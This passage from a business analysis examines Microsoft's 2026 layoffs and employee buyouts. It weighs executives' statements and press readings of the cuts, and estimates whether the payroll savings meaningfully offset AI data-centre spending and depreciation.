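Coleman gave her fullest explanation in the memo of 6 July, where she recalled her promise to share the "why" behind Microsoft's decisions. She wrote that technology was changing faster than she had ever seen at the company. Customers' needs and "the business models that serve them" were also shifting, she wrote, so Microsoft had to change the work its people did. She added that companies cannot choose whether their industry changes.

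The memo is vague about what was changing, but Nadella gave one concrete example on the April earnings call. Microsoft has long charged for much of its software by the user. Nadella told investors that every such business would also come to charge for usage, as customers hand more work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Microsoft had just announced that GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, would switch to usage-based pricing on 1 June.

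A company that charges for usage earns more when customers use its software more, so it may need fewer people to sell licences and more engineers to get customers' systems running. The Frontier Company, whose engineers work alongside customers, fits this explanation, as do the cuts in the commercial business. The Xbox cuts fit less well, but Xbox's financial problems could account for them.

Coleman also wrote that the roles eliminated that day "are not being replaced by AI", but that "some of the tasks we do every day can now be automated". Her denial covers only the 4,800 jobs in the July announcement, and only whether AI would do the work. She made no promise about later cuts and did not discuss what Microsoft was spending on AI.

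Her two statements are compatible, because a job consists of many tasks. If software takes over a fifth of a ten-person team's work, eight people can do the rest, even though the software has not replaced any one person. Coleman did not say that this had happened at Microsoft, and the lesson she drew from automation was that employees had to keep learning. But her denial rules out this kind of job loss only if she meant "replaced" in a broad sense.

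Coleman did not try to reassure people too much, which is the best evidence of good faith in the memo. She listed Microsoft's efforts to avoid layoffs, including redeployment, training and voluntary programmes, but also warned of "more changes ahead".

### October: "the right talent in the right places"

Coleman did not mention AI in the October memo, as Millward pointed out. She did not mention layoffs either, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees*. She addressed the exit offer to people who "may be considering a future outside the company", and wrote that it gave participating organisations "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs".

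Coleman promised to help the people who stayed build new skills and, where it made sense, find other roles inside the company. GamingBolt's *Microsoft is Providing a “Voluntary Exit Offer” to Around 60,000 Employees* quotes this part of the memo at length. OPB attributes some of the memo's lines to Hood, the finance chief, but Coleman wrote them.

A Microsoft spokesperson said AI was not driving the buyout programmes, OPB reported. A spokesperson also told John that Microsoft wanted "the right talent in the right places" and people who would help it "move as quickly as we need". Hood said she expected low uptake because of "the growth opportunities here at Microsoft".

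The exit offer alone can't put the right talent in the right places. Microsoft chose which teams could take part, but eligibility did not depend on performance, and eligible employees decide whether to leave. To change the mix of skills, managers would have to hire or transfer people into at least some of the vacated jobs. Microsoft's explanation makes most sense if managers intend to do that.

### What reporters added

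Many news reports, including Wagner and Ford's in April, connected the departures to the cost of AI. At that time, only Meta had made that connection itself. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeated it to investors on 29 April, saying that a leaner company would move faster while "helping to offset the substantial investments we're making" (CFO Dive). Hood spoke to Microsoft's investors the same day and made no such connection for Microsoft.

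Immediately after forecasting a lower headcount, Hood said that operating expenses would still grow by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage in FY27, partly because of AI investment in "compute, data, and talent". She did not say that a smaller workforce would help offset AI costs, but an investor could easily conclude that it would, and Hood may have been happy for them to do so.

After reporting the spokesperson's denial, OPB noted that Microsoft had been cutting staff for several years while investing billions in AI infrastructure. That is accurate, but it shows only that the cuts and the investment happened at the same time. GamingBolt called the exit offer part of Microsoft's "cost-cutting measures", and Windows Central suggested that layoffs might follow it, as they had followed the retirement offer. Microsoft had given neither explanation.

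Reporters had some reason not to rely on the official wording. Executives had reportedly said the March hiring freeze was needed to cut costs and raise margins, but Coleman did not give employees that reason for the buyouts. Her wording could also be so gentle that it was unclear. In July she wrote that four game studios would "operate under new management". GamingBolt reports that Xbox is divesting the studios, which it names as Compulsion Games, Double Fine Productions, Undead Labs and Ninja Theory.

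### The closest an executive came to linking job cuts and AI spending

No Microsoft executive is known to have said that either buyout would help pay for AI. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, came closest, but he was speaking about job cuts in general.

In a 2026 post about jobs and AI, Smith attributed layoffs across the technology industry partly to companies' desire to offset capital spending on AI, GeekWire reported, and partly to geopolitical uncertainty, trade tensions and earlier over-hiring. In an interview about the post, he said the cost of capital expansion made it harder to pay for "the employment bubbles we've had", particularly those that began in 2020.

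Smith was describing the industry, and he partly blamed past hiring when he referred to "employment bubbles." But the interview was partly about Microsoft's own job cuts, and he did not say the company was an exception. His remark is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October denial if that denial covers AI spending, but not if the spokesperson meant only that software was not taking over people's jobs.

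Smith had made this distinction in 2025. Shortly after that July's layoffs, he said efficiency gains from AI "were not a predominant factor" in them, according to Thurrott's *Yes, AI is to Blame for the Microsoft Layoffs*. He also acknowledged that rising capital spending had added to the pressure to reduce operating costs (GeekWire). He said those costs were "more about the number of employees than anything else".

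Thurrott concluded that AI was behind the 2025 layoffs after all, which is fair if "AI" includes spending on data centres. But Smith had admitted only that AI spending created pressure to cut staff, and he continued to deny that AI productivity had made the staff unnecessary. The difference matters for deciding whether Microsoft's statements contradict each other.

Nadella described a similar trade-off for customers on the April call. He said their technology budgets would have to change to pay for AI, perhaps through "reallocation from other line items on the income statement, like OpEx". He did not apply the idea to Microsoft's own operating expenses, which include payroll.

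### Can Microsoft expect to shrink without trying to?

Hood forecast that Microsoft would employ fewer people by the end of FY27. In October a spokesperson told John that the exit offer was not intended to reduce the workforce significantly. Both statements could be true.

Hood's forecast covered the whole company, which would shrink in FY27 unless it hired enough people to replace the employees who volunteered to leave in the spring and those laid off in July. Some of those departures may also be spread over the year. GamingBolt reports that Xbox first announced about 1,600 cuts and planned 1,600 more before the fiscal year ended. The forecast could therefore come true even if nobody took the exit offer.

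The spokesperson was talking only about the buyout. Microsoft expected fewer than 3,000 people, or about 1.3% of its workforce, to accept it, and managers could refill their jobs. The Next Web reported that the March hiring freeze also covered only some areas, while Microsoft kept recruiting in others. On this reading, the buyout mostly changes who works at Microsoft, whereas the earlier cuts make the company smaller.

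The statements conflict if Microsoft leaves the vacated jobs empty. Every acceptance would then contribute to the lower headcount that Hood had forecast, and presenting the programme as anything other than a reduction would be misleading.

Coleman's case for voluntary programmes points towards this second reading. In July she described them as a way to "reduce the need for job eliminations", and in October she wrote that the exit offer built on what Microsoft had learned from the retirement programme. But a voluntary departure prevents a layoff only if Microsoft doesn't replace the person who leaves. Suppose it wants to reduce a team from 100 people to 95. If five people volunteer to leave and nobody takes their places, it doesn't have to lay anyone off. If it replaces them with five people who have different skills, the team is back at 100 and still has five people too many.

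The spokesperson's statement therefore depends largely on the word "significantly". Even if Microsoft refilled none of the jobs, losing fewer than 3,000 people would be a small reduction for a company of 223,000, and the statement would still be reasonably accurate. John's summary, that Microsoft "insists the program isn't about shrinking", is harder to defend, because Hood had already told investors that the company would get smaller as part of a plan.

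### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Outsiders would need several facts that Microsoft has not published to test its account properly:

- Whether it refills the jobs of people who accept a buyout. The next annual report should show whether total headcount fell, but a total can't show which jobs Microsoft filled again.
- How far it expects headcount to fall in FY27. Hood gave only the direction, and CFO Dive noted in April that Microsoft had not disclosed the scale of its latest cuts, their exact timing or the business units affected.
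- A company-wide breakdown of the July layoffs by occupation. Without one, nobody outside Microsoft can check Coleman's statement that AI was not replacing the people who lost their jobs.
- Which everyday tasks it has automated, and how much working time this has saved.
- How much it expects the two buyouts to save in salaries each year, and whether it has already assigned that money to something else.
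- What will happen in teams where few people accept the exit offer. When Coleman warned in July of similar changes elsewhere, she did not say which parts of the business she meant or when the changes would come.

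## How observers read the cuts

Observers have interpreted the departures from Microsoft in four main ways: as savings to protect profit while AI costs rise, as a sign that AI lets smaller teams do the work, as an ordinary reshuffle after years of fast hiring, and as a polite way to shed expensive veterans or prepare for layoffs. Most hold more than one of these views. Some sell services to large employers or to Microsoft's customers, which may influence their interpretations.

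### Savings to protect profit margins

Most of the business press links the cuts to AI spending. Herrera wrote in October that Microsoft had been cutting headcount to trim costs while it invested billions in data centres. Marketplace's *Why companies offer buyouts versus layoffs* (2026) reported that the company wanted to offset its AI investments. Both stated this motive as fact, though Microsoft has never given it.

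Shanthi M (2025) reports in *Microsoft Layoffs Show ‘Commitment' To Profitable Growth Amid Surging AI Costs* that, after the July 2025 layoffs, a Barclays analyst judged the cuts would be "additive" to profit margins in fiscal year 2026. Banks like Barclays advise investors on whether to buy the shares, so their analysts care mainly about how the cuts affect profit, which is a separate question from why Microsoft made them.

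The best argument for this explanation is that managers can cut payroll, a large cost, fairly quickly, while the AI spending is hard to stop. The newsletter The Heart of Tech (2026) called staff cuts "one of the levers available to protect margin" as infrastructure costs rise. Investors had also given Microsoft a reason to cut costs. Shortly before the July layoffs, MarketWatch's *Microsoft is reportedly planning thousands of layoffs as it spends on AI* described growing worry about capital expenditure at the largest technology companies. GeekWire (2026) reported that Wall Street was pressing Microsoft to hold down operating expenses, and that its shares had fallen 30% in nine months.

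Some economists see the exit offer as part of a wider shift in the industry "toward fewer workers and more equipment", John reported. Sanchit Vir Gogia, who runs the technology research firm Greyhound Research, made a similar argument in April, saying in longform.social's *Microsoft to offer voluntary retirement buyouts* (2026) that companies were moving from "labour-heavy coordination models towards compute-heavy execution models". If he is right, the money will not return to payroll once the current data centres are finished. Gogia also said the buyout was about "precision", which is harder to accept because Microsoft chose only who was eligible, and those employees decided whether to leave.

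CRN's *Microsoft Reveals Upcoming Employee Buyouts As Q3 Earnings Near* reported the April news alongside a forecast from KeyBanc, an investment bank, that Microsoft's quarterly capital expenditure would be $2.6 billion above Wall Street's expectations. The forecast helps explain why investors might worry about costs, but it is not about payroll.

The October offer fits this explanation less well than the July layoffs do. Herrera reported that the shares had risen about 25% in the six months before the offer. Tsai (2026), in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue*, quoted results showing that operating income grew 21% in FY26, while revenue grew 18%. Azhar (2026), in *Microsoft is making room for machines*, a post in his technology newsletter Exponential View, rejected the idea that Microsoft was cutting staff to pay for data centres, and stressed that its margins had never been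 higher. High margins don't rule that idea out, because they may be partly the result of four years with almost no growth in headcount.

Microsoft's choice of a buyout is a better objection. Marketplace reported that investors prefer forced layoffs, which bring quicker savings that are easier to measure. A company in a hurry to save money probably wouldn't choose an offer that it expected fewer than 5% of people to accept.

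### Smaller teams with AI

Domenique Camacho Moran, a partner at the employment law firm Farrell Fritz, thinks buyouts are spreading because businesses have decided they need fewer employees. She named AI and financial pressure as causes in an interview for *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026). Her firm represents Fortune 500 companies and large universities, so she knows how employers think about these offers but also has reason to describe them kindly.

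Moran, however, said Microsoft's own staff were "doing jobs they need, maybe at prices that are too high". If she is right, AI has not made those jobs unnecessary, and the company would want to fill them with lower-paid people.

Merill Fernando, a former Microsoft product manager, called for a smaller workforce that uses AI agents more widely. He had worked on Entra, which controls who can log in to a company's systems. His example, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Announces Voluntary Exit Offer as Former Manager Urges Leaner AI Teams* (2026), was managed identities, a feature that lets applications use Microsoft's cloud services without storing passwords in their code. Fernando said Microsoft's own teams were slow to adopt it because each had its own priorities and decision-makers. EconoTimes found that Microsoft previewed the feature in 2017 and later tracked what was holding back its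 adoption. EconoTimes could not confirm Fernando's explanation for the delay.

Fernando's example is about having too many teams. Fewer teams might have agreed sooner in 2017, even without AI agents. He was also saying what Microsoft ought to do, which is weak evidence of why it made the buyout offer. He criticized how the company had treated people, saying that layoffs, relocations and performance plans had harmed former colleagues and their families.

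The Heart of Tech made the strongest case that AI has reduced the number of people Microsoft needs. It called Coleman's July denial "accurate and beside the point", because AI can change how many people a company thinks it needs without taking over any particular person's job. Brad Smith partly supported this when he told GeekWire that developers now spend less of their time coding, but he said other work was growing, including product management, software design and direct work with customers. Microsoft could use the time saved to shrink its teams or to give them different work.

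Azhar answered "not-yet" to the idea that AI agents had made staff unnecessary, and argued that Microsoft was betting on becoming far more productive than it already is. His main evidence is revenue per employee, which has risen by two-thirds since 2022 to $1.5 million. But that is a poor measure of how much AI has helped employees. Much of Microsoft's growth comes from renting out computing power, and a new data centre can bring in a lot of revenue with few extra staff, so revenue per employee would have risen even if nobody worked any faster.

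Work can also leave a company without being automated. Corey Kirkendoll runs 5K Technical Services, a Texas firm that provides Microsoft products and support. He told CRN that the April buyout signalled "an AI-first, efficiency-driven model", but also that having fewer employees could make Microsoft rely more on its 500,000 outside partners. His firm is one of those partners and could benefit. If he is right, some of the work will move to other companies.

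### Ordinary reallocation after fast hiring

John found that outside economists largely agreed with Microsoft that the exit offer was not about cutting headcount. Joseph Phillips, a professor of economics and former business school dean at Seattle University, told John that he did not see it as a plan for major downsizing. He said Microsoft grew from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to 228,000 in 2024 and is now only slightly smaller, despite announcing about 20,000 layoffs since then. "They have been hiring while they have been laying people off," he said.

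The July layoffs in Washington, Microsoft's home state, support Phillips's view. Microsoft cut 605 jobs there, in fields ranging from software engineering and data science to marketing and game design, but GeekWire reported that continued hiring was expected to keep the company's workforce in the state at about 52,000. Microsoft was also reducing traditional sales and consulting roles while planning to place 6,000 Frontier Company engineers with customers. Coleman told GeekWire that the company needed "more engineering excellence in the customer space".

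GeekWire reported that about 1,600 of the 4,800 July cuts were at Xbox, and that later layoffs were expected to bring the Xbox total to about 3,200 by the end of the fiscal year. Mithun MK had counted all 3,200 in the July round. GeekWire is probably right, because it interviewed Coleman and Smith, and GamingBolt described the same two stages. If so, the rest of Microsoft lost about 3,200 jobs in July, twice as many as by Mithun MK's count, and the change in sales and consulting mattered more than it first appeared.

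A former employee's experience shows how reallocation can fail. In a comment on the forum Hacker News that Tsai quotes, a user called AbbeFaria described resigning from a Level 63 job in June after eight years at Microsoft. AbbeFaria described constant reorganisations and work that did not match their abilities. Two other teams had turned them down, and by their last six months they had almost nothing to do. This is one anonymous account, but it describes the kind of employee Microsoft could sensibly pay to leave and then replace.

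Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, blamed earlier hiring more directly. PBS's *Microsoft's largest layoff in years hits Xbox* quotes him on the July 2025 layoffs: "I think they overhired over the years." He thought Microsoft was cutting costs at Xbox and in older parts of the business while concentrating on AI and the cloud.

Azhar disagrees. He wrote that Microsoft added 58,000 people during the pandemic, in the two years to June 2022, but that headcount has barely grown since and the company must have absorbed any surplus long ago. He also noted that the exit offer was open to people who had joined long before the pandemic. This is a good argument against Ives but a weaker one against Phillips, because a company can employ the right number of people overall and still have too many in one department and too few in another.

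AI also plays a part in reallocation, because many of the new jobs exist to help customers use it. AI can therefore determine where Microsoft hires even if it has replaced hardly any workers.

Microsoft denies that AI is behind its job cuts, so it is a poor fit for the charge of AI washing, which critics of the technology industry often make against companies that they think blame AI for cuts made for other reasons. Tech Brew's *Microsoft’s buyout math* (2026) described an "AI alibi" across the industry, but the companies it described as blaming AI were Meta, which cited the cost of its investments, and the payments company Block, which cut about 40% of its staff. Microsoft's critics are more likely to accuse it of playing down AI's role, as Thurrott did in 2025.

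### Costly veterans, or a first step before layoffs

Tech Brew wrote that with the April offer, Microsoft's "old guard" was being ushered out, or choosing to go, as the company moved away from the Windows and Office business that its veterans had built. HCAMag, which covers human resources, wrote that the AI era rewards "a different kind of employee base" from the one Microsoft had spent five decades building.

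The Rule of 70 is the best evidence for this view, because Microsoft selected people by age and length of service, which often go with higher pay but have little to do with whether it still needs a particular job. Moran's remark about "prices that are too high" is consistent with this. She also said an employer might prefer volunteers because, before a layoff, it has to assess each person's skills and performance to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Nita Chhinzer, who teaches organisational management at the University of Guelph, told Marketplace that a buyout also lets an employer shift responsibility to the employee: "we didn't pick you, you picked to be unemployed".

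But the spring offer excluded Microsoft's most expensive employees, those above Level 67. Phil Spencer and Rajesh Jha, senior executives whom Tech Brew counted among the old guard, were far above that limit. The October offer fits this reading even less well, since Bishop reported that it had no age or service requirement. Long service still raises the severance payment, so veterans may be more likely to accept, but Microsoft did not single them out.

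Dare Obasanjo, who comments on the technology industry on the social network Mastodon, posted that a manager had advised a high performer, who had received 200% of the target bonus and stock, to take voluntary retirement. Such an employee would be expensive, so the story could support the idea that Microsoft wanted to save on pay. But it is second-hand, and the manager may simply have thought the package was a good deal for the employee.

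Other observers expect layoffs to follow. Windows Central pointed out that large companies commonly offer voluntary exits before layoffs, and Azhar agreed that the October offer might be "the prelude" to layoffs. Chhinzer sees the growing use of buyouts as a sign that companies are planning six months or a year ahead.

Like Millward, Obasanjo applied the spring acceptance rate to the October offer, but he went further and concluded that Microsoft "needs 18,000 people to leave" and will lay off staff if too few do. Nothing shows that Microsoft set such a target.

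Coleman told GeekWire that uptake of the spring programme had been in line with expectations. Microsoft still laid off 4,800 people, though the volunteers had reduced the number. This also casts doubt on the idea that the company turns to layoffs only when too few people volunteer. Coleman said Microsoft was exploring whether to make voluntary exits a regular option, perhaps every year. If it does, a new offer will be much weaker evidence that layoffs are coming.

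Tech Brew warned that the buyouts could be the start of "more drastic cuts" if Microsoft's AI spending did not produce a business that could support itself. In January Microsoft had 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, or 3.3% of its Microsoft 365 subscribers. Nadella put the number at over 30 million in his annual letter, which Tsai quotes. That growth makes it less likely that the AI business will fail to support itself, though Microsoft could still lay people off for other reasons.

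### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what outsiders should see at Microsoft over the next year or two if each explanation is right. The last explanation has two rows because its two parts lead to different predictions.

| | Which teams shrink | Vacated jobs | Pay | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting margins | Slow-growing or less profitable ones | Left empty, or moved somewhere cheaper | Total payroll grows more slowly than revenue | Rises, with deeper staff cuts when it rises faster |
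| Smaller teams with AI | Those whose work AI does well, such as coding | Left empty while output holds up | May rise for those who stay, if each produces more | Rises inside the teams that shrink, as they use more AI |
| Ordinary reallocation | Declining ones, while others grow | Replaced by new jobs elsewhere in the company | Depends on the skills Microsoft is hiring | Has little to do with the size of the cuts |
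| Shedding costly veterans | Those with many long-serving staff, but only briefly | Filled by cheaper people | Average pay falls | Has little to do with the size of the cuts |
| First step before layoffs | Those that received the offer, especially where few accept | Left empty | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

A rise in Microsoft's total computing budget would be weak evidence for any explanation of the cuts, because the budget will almost certainly rise whichever one is right. It would be more useful to know whether a particular department, such as finance, now spends more on AI and employs fewer people. A fall in average pay would be good evidence that Microsoft had replaced veteran employees with lower-paid ones, but a rise would not rule this out, because the company may also be hiring expensive AI engineers.

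The choice of teams gives mixed evidence so far about Microsoft's motives. Most of the July cuts were in Xbox, sales and consulting, which fits both a drive for profit and a change in the kinds of people Microsoft needs. The October offer reportedly includes software teams, finance and human resources, which all do work that AI can help with. It reportedly covers Copilot, which is growing fast and so would not have been chosen simply for being unprofitable. But Microsoft left marketing out of the offer, even though AI can do much of the writing there too.

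The timing of any further layoffs could test the idea that buyouts come before layoffs. In the spring, 74 days passed between the offer and the layoffs. The same interval after 26 October ends on 8 January 2027, about a week after the volunteers are due to leave. January layoffs would support Windows Central's view more strongly if they were in the teams that received the exit offer than if they were in sales, which did not receive it.

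### Which explanations can be true together

Using AI to run smaller teams can also protect margins, because a team that does the same work with fewer people costs less. The Heart of Tech argued that both were happening, and Moran named both AI and financial pressure. Replacing veterans with cheaper staff would also help margins, even without automation.

The idea that buyouts come before layoffs is compatible with every other explanation, because a company could follow that order whether it wanted to save money, automate work or change its mix of skills.

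Reallocation is harder to combine with the others, because Microsoft can't save the salary from an empty job and also spend it on a hire elsewhere. But across a company of 223,000 people, it can do some of each. If it left half the vacated jobs empty and moved the rest to growing teams, Phillips and the Barclays analyst would both be partly right.

They would still disagree about what would have happened without the AI boom. If Microsoft is mainly protecting its margins from the cost of AI, it would have cut fewer jobs had it built fewer data centres. If it is mainly moving people out of declining businesses, it would have made most of the same cuts anyway. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, but three factual questions would narrow the disagreement:

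1. Does a smaller payroll save enough to make a real difference to the cost of data centres? If the savings are tiny beside the spending, it is hard to argue that Microsoft cut jobs mainly to pay for AI, although they could still help it meet a target for profit.
2. Has AI taken over enough work for Microsoft to need fewer people? If teams produce as much as before with fewer staff and no extra help from outside firms, Moran and The Heart of Tech have a strong case. If Microsoft has mostly hired people with other skills, Phillips does.
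3. Who accepts the buyouts, and does Microsoft replace them? Many departures among highly paid veterans, followed by cheaper hires, would suggest that Microsoft used the offers to save on pay. If people of all ages leave and most of the new jobs are in other teams, reallocation is the better explanation.

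## Whether a smaller payroll helps pay for data centres

The people leaving Microsoft through the two buyouts and the July layoffs probably cost it about $3 billion a year. That is less than 2% of its capital expenditure for 2026, or about a week's spending. Saving that amount would raise Microsoft's operating margin, the share of revenue left as profit after running costs, by nearly one percentage point, which is enough for investors to notice. The cuts would therefore do little for Microsoft if it is short of cash, but would help more if it is trying to protect its reported profit.

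### The spending record

Microsoft's capital expenditure was $41 billion in the June quarter, 69% more than a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). It rose to $45.2 billion in the September quarter. In *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Hood forecasts more than $50 billion for the December quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capital expenditure | Cash paid for property and equipment | Free cash flow |
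|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $31.9 billion | $30.9 billion | $15.8 billion |
| April to June | $41.0 billion | $35.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| July to September | $45.2 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion |
| October to December (forecast) | Over $50 billion | No forecast | No forecast |

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus what it pays for property and equipment. The two spending columns differ mainly because of finance leases. When Microsoft takes a data centre on a finance lease, it counts the full value as capital expenditure when the lease starts but pays the owner over many years.

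Most of the money goes on equipment that wears out or becomes outdated quickly. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up about two-thirds of the total in the June quarter and about three-quarters in the September quarter.

### Why the 2026 forecast fell from $190 billion to $170 billion

In April Hood forecast capital expenditure of roughly $190 billion for calendar year 2026, which Fortune (2026) put at 61% more than in 2025. Microsoft's transcript of the call shows that about $25 billion of the forecast came from higher component prices, so that part would buy no extra capacity. Hood lowered the forecast to about $175 billion in July and about $170 billion in October. Only the October reduction means Microsoft is adding less capacity in 2026 than it planned.

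The July change came from how Microsoft counts leases. US accounting rules treat a lease much like a purchase, and call it a finance lease, if it covers most of the asset's useful life. Companies commonly draw the line at 75%. Until June Microsoft assumed that a data centre lasts 15 years, so a 15-year lease covered the building's whole life and counted as a finance lease. Since 1 July it has assumed 25 years. The same lease on the same building, at the same rent, now covers 60% of the building's life and would normally be an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capital expenditure.

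Hood said in July that her expectations for the year were otherwise unchanged, according to Microsoft. She expected the longer lives to add very little to operating income in FY27. They may even slightly reduce free cash flow over time, because rent on an operating lease lowers it, while most payments on a finance lease count as debt repayment and do not.

Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft* that the company's forecast of more than $50 billion for the September quarter already included the change in lease accounting. The actual figure was about $5 billion lower because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. Those deliveries have moved to the first half of 2027, when Hood expects spending to accelerate. Under the old lease accounting, the total for 2026 would be about $185 billion.

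### What the departures save

The table estimates salary savings from the 4,800 job cuts that Coleman announced in July, plus an assumed 2,700 acceptances of the retirement offer and 3,000 of the exit offer. The likely range for the retirement offer is 2,600 to 3,000. The figure for the exit offer is 5% of those eligible, the top of Microsoft's forecast. The estimate also assumes that nobody fills the vacated jobs.

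| | People | At $200,000 each | At $300,000 each | At $400,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement offer | 2,700 | $0.54 billion | $0.81 billion | $1.08 billion |
| July layoffs | 4,800 | $0.96 billion | $1.44 billion | $1.92 billion |
| Exit offer | 3,000 | $0.60 billion | $0.90 billion | $1.20 billion |
| **Yearly saving** | **10,500** | **$2.10 billion** | **$3.15 billion** | **$4.20 billion** |
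| Share of $170 billion | | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

The middle column is a reasonable guess for experienced US staff. The hypothetical engineer at Level 64 earned $208,000. Stock awards cost Microsoft an average of about $55,000 per employee in FY26, and her health cover cost $22,800. Together these come to about $286,000 before any bonus, pension contribution or payroll tax.

The average for the whole company is probably lower. Microsoft's operating expenses in FY26 came to $315,000 per employee, but that figure also includes computing, advertising and much else. It leaves out some staff costs that are recorded under cost of goods sold, which would raise the average. Some of the people eligible for the exit offer are in India, where pay is lower.

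Under the middle assumption, the retirement offer saves $0.81 billion a year, less than 0.5% of the capital expenditure forecast in either July or October. All three rounds together save $3.15 billion, about an eighth of what the rise in component prices alone added to the spending forecast.

The saving would halve if Microsoft refilled half the jobs at the same pay. Xbox also reportedly planned about 1,600 further cuts before the end of FY27, which would save another $0.5 billion a year.

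Microsoft also has to pay people to leave. Judging by its results, the retirement offer cost at most about $810 million, which takes about a year of saved salaries to recover. The exit offer will probably save little in FY27. Those who accept leave on 31 December, halfway through the fiscal year, so for an employee paid $300,000 a year, a $150,000 package would cancel out the six months of salary saved. Hood included an estimate of the cost in her forecast for the December quarter but did not disclose the amount.

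### Depreciation is a fairer comparison

It makes more sense to compare a year's saved salaries with yearly depreciation than with a year's capital expenditure. Microsoft pays for a server once, but it would have paid the salaries every year, so the comparison with capital expenditure makes the saving look too small.

If Microsoft buys $100 billion of equipment and expects it to last six years, its costs rise by about $16.7 billion a year. Savings from the retirement offer would cover about 5% of that, and savings from all three rounds would cover about 19%. If the equipment lasted only four years, the yearly cost would be $25 billion and savings from the three rounds would cover 13%.

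The saving looks larger still beside the increase in Microsoft's reported depreciation, amortization and other such charges, which rose from $29.4 billion in FY25 to $38.5 billion in FY26. A saving of $3.15 billion could offset about a third of that $9.1 billion increase, though it would pay for very little of the new equipment.

The offset won't last, because each year of heavy spending adds more depreciation. The equipment Microsoft is buying in 2026 will probably add more than $20 billion a year once it is all running, although depreciation on some older equipment will end. If Microsoft bought $100 billion of equipment depreciated over six years in each of three years, the yearly charge would reach $50 billion. The saving from these departures would still be about $3 billion, plus any pay rises the leavers would have received. To keep pace with depreciation, Microsoft would have to make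 similar cuts every year, and larger ones if its spending kept growing.

No analyst is known to have published an estimate of how many jobs Microsoft would have to cut to offset its AI depreciation. If each job cut saved $300,000 a year, Microsoft would have to cut about 56,000 jobs, a quarter of its workforce, to offset $16.7 billion in annual depreciation. Offsetting only the increase in FY26 would take about 30,000 job cuts.

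| Cost per employee | Jobs needed to offset $16.7 billion a year | Share of 223,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 83,000 | 37% |
| $300,000 | 56,000 | 25% |
| $400,000 | 42,000 | 19% |

Even on the most favourable of these assumptions, Microsoft would need to lose four times as many people as the 10,500 in the three rounds, and it has announced no cuts near that size. Customers are covering the cost of the data centres instead. Microsoft's revenue grew by $50.1 billion in FY26 and operating income by $26.7 billion, after deducting all the extra depreciation.

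### Research computing and staff in the same budget

The case for a link between jobs and AI spending is stronger for operating expenses, which include both research computing and most salaries. A manager who wants more computing on a fixed operating budget therefore has a reason to employ fewer people.

Microsoft's results fit this pattern. Operating expenses rose by $4.9 billion in FY26, to $70.2 billion, while headcount fell by 2%. Research and development accounted for $3.1 billion of the increase. Hood has repeatedly attributed the growth in operating expenses to research computing and talent.

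The estimated saving of $3.15 billion almost equals the FY26 increase in research and development spending, but not all of it would reduce operating expenses. When Hood forecast the cost of the retirement offer, she put about 39% of it under cost of goods sold. If all the saved salaries are split the same way, operating expenses would fall by about $1.9 billion a year, enough to cover roughly 60% of another research and development increase of that size.

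A saving of $1.9 billion a year would make a visible difference to Microsoft's quarterly results. It amounts to nearly $500 million a quarter, or between 2% and 3% of quarterly operating expenses. Those were $19.9 billion in the June quarter, when Microsoft booked the cost of the retirement offer, and about $16.6 billion in the September quarter, judging by the 6% growth that Hood reported. She forecast $18.5 billion to $18.6 billion for the December quarter. Without the full saving, the mid-to-high single-digit growth in operating expenses that she forecast for FY27 would be nearly three percentage points higher.

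Smith's 2025 remark about pressure on operating costs is consistent with this. GeekWire reported that he made it after a year in which Microsoft's capital expenditure was an estimated $80 billion. The forecast for 2026 is more than twice that.

Hood said something close to this in October, when the Jefferies analyst Brent Thill asked how Microsoft could sustain both high growth and high margins. She began by saying that the best solution was revenue growth. She also said the company had made "a very active choice" about operating expenses, which should go towards building new things or providing security and quality. She did not mention headcount in her answer.

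This argument has two problems. Microsoft does not publish how much of its research budget goes on machines and how much on people, so higher pay for AI researchers could account for part of the increase. Research and development spending also grew just as fast in FY25, by 10%, when headcount barely changed, which suggests that having fewer staff made the expansion cheaper but was not necessary for it.

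### Microsoft could afford the spending without the cuts

Microsoft's operating income in FY26 was $155.2 billion. Its *FY27 Q1* results show $45.9 billion for the September quarter, 21% more than a year earlier. The company has also paid for its property and equipment from the cash its business generates, with $67 billion left over in FY26.

Microsoft returned more than $43 billion of that cash to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. If it had needed another $3 billion for data centres, it could have bought back fewer shares, so it probably didn't have to lay people off to keep building.

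Microsoft's cash position is a little weaker than it looks, though. Cash from operations grew by $46.8 billion in FY26, but payments for property and equipment grew by $51.4 billion, so free cash flow fell from $71.6 billion to $67 billion. Cash and short-term investments fell by nearly $18 billion over the year. In October Hood said Microsoft expected free cash flow to stay positive in FY27 but would also seek other funding when the terms were attractive.

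The Information added that Microsoft stays cash-flow positive partly because it leases much more data centre capacity from other companies than Amazon or Google does. Both rivals had negative cash flow because of their AI investments when they reported results in the summer. Leasing keeps Microsoft's capital expenditure down for now but could leave it with less control over its costs later.

The payroll saving is still not an important source of cash. Microsoft spends more than $50 billion a quarter, so $3.15 billion covers about six days. If the company ran short, borrowing or buying back fewer shares would provide far more money than the departures have.

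### How the savings affect margins

Microsoft can pay its bills without the payroll saving, but investors may still care about it because they value the company largely on its future profits. AI is already reducing one measure of profitability. Microsoft's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering its products, fell from 68.8% in FY25 to 67.9% in FY26. Hood attributed the decline in the last two quarters of the year partly to investment in AI infrastructure.

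Operating margin rose over the same period, from 45.6% to 46.8%, even though gross margin fell. Operating expenses grew much more slowly than revenue, dropping from 23.2% of revenue to 21.2%, which more than offset the extra cost of delivering AI and cloud services.

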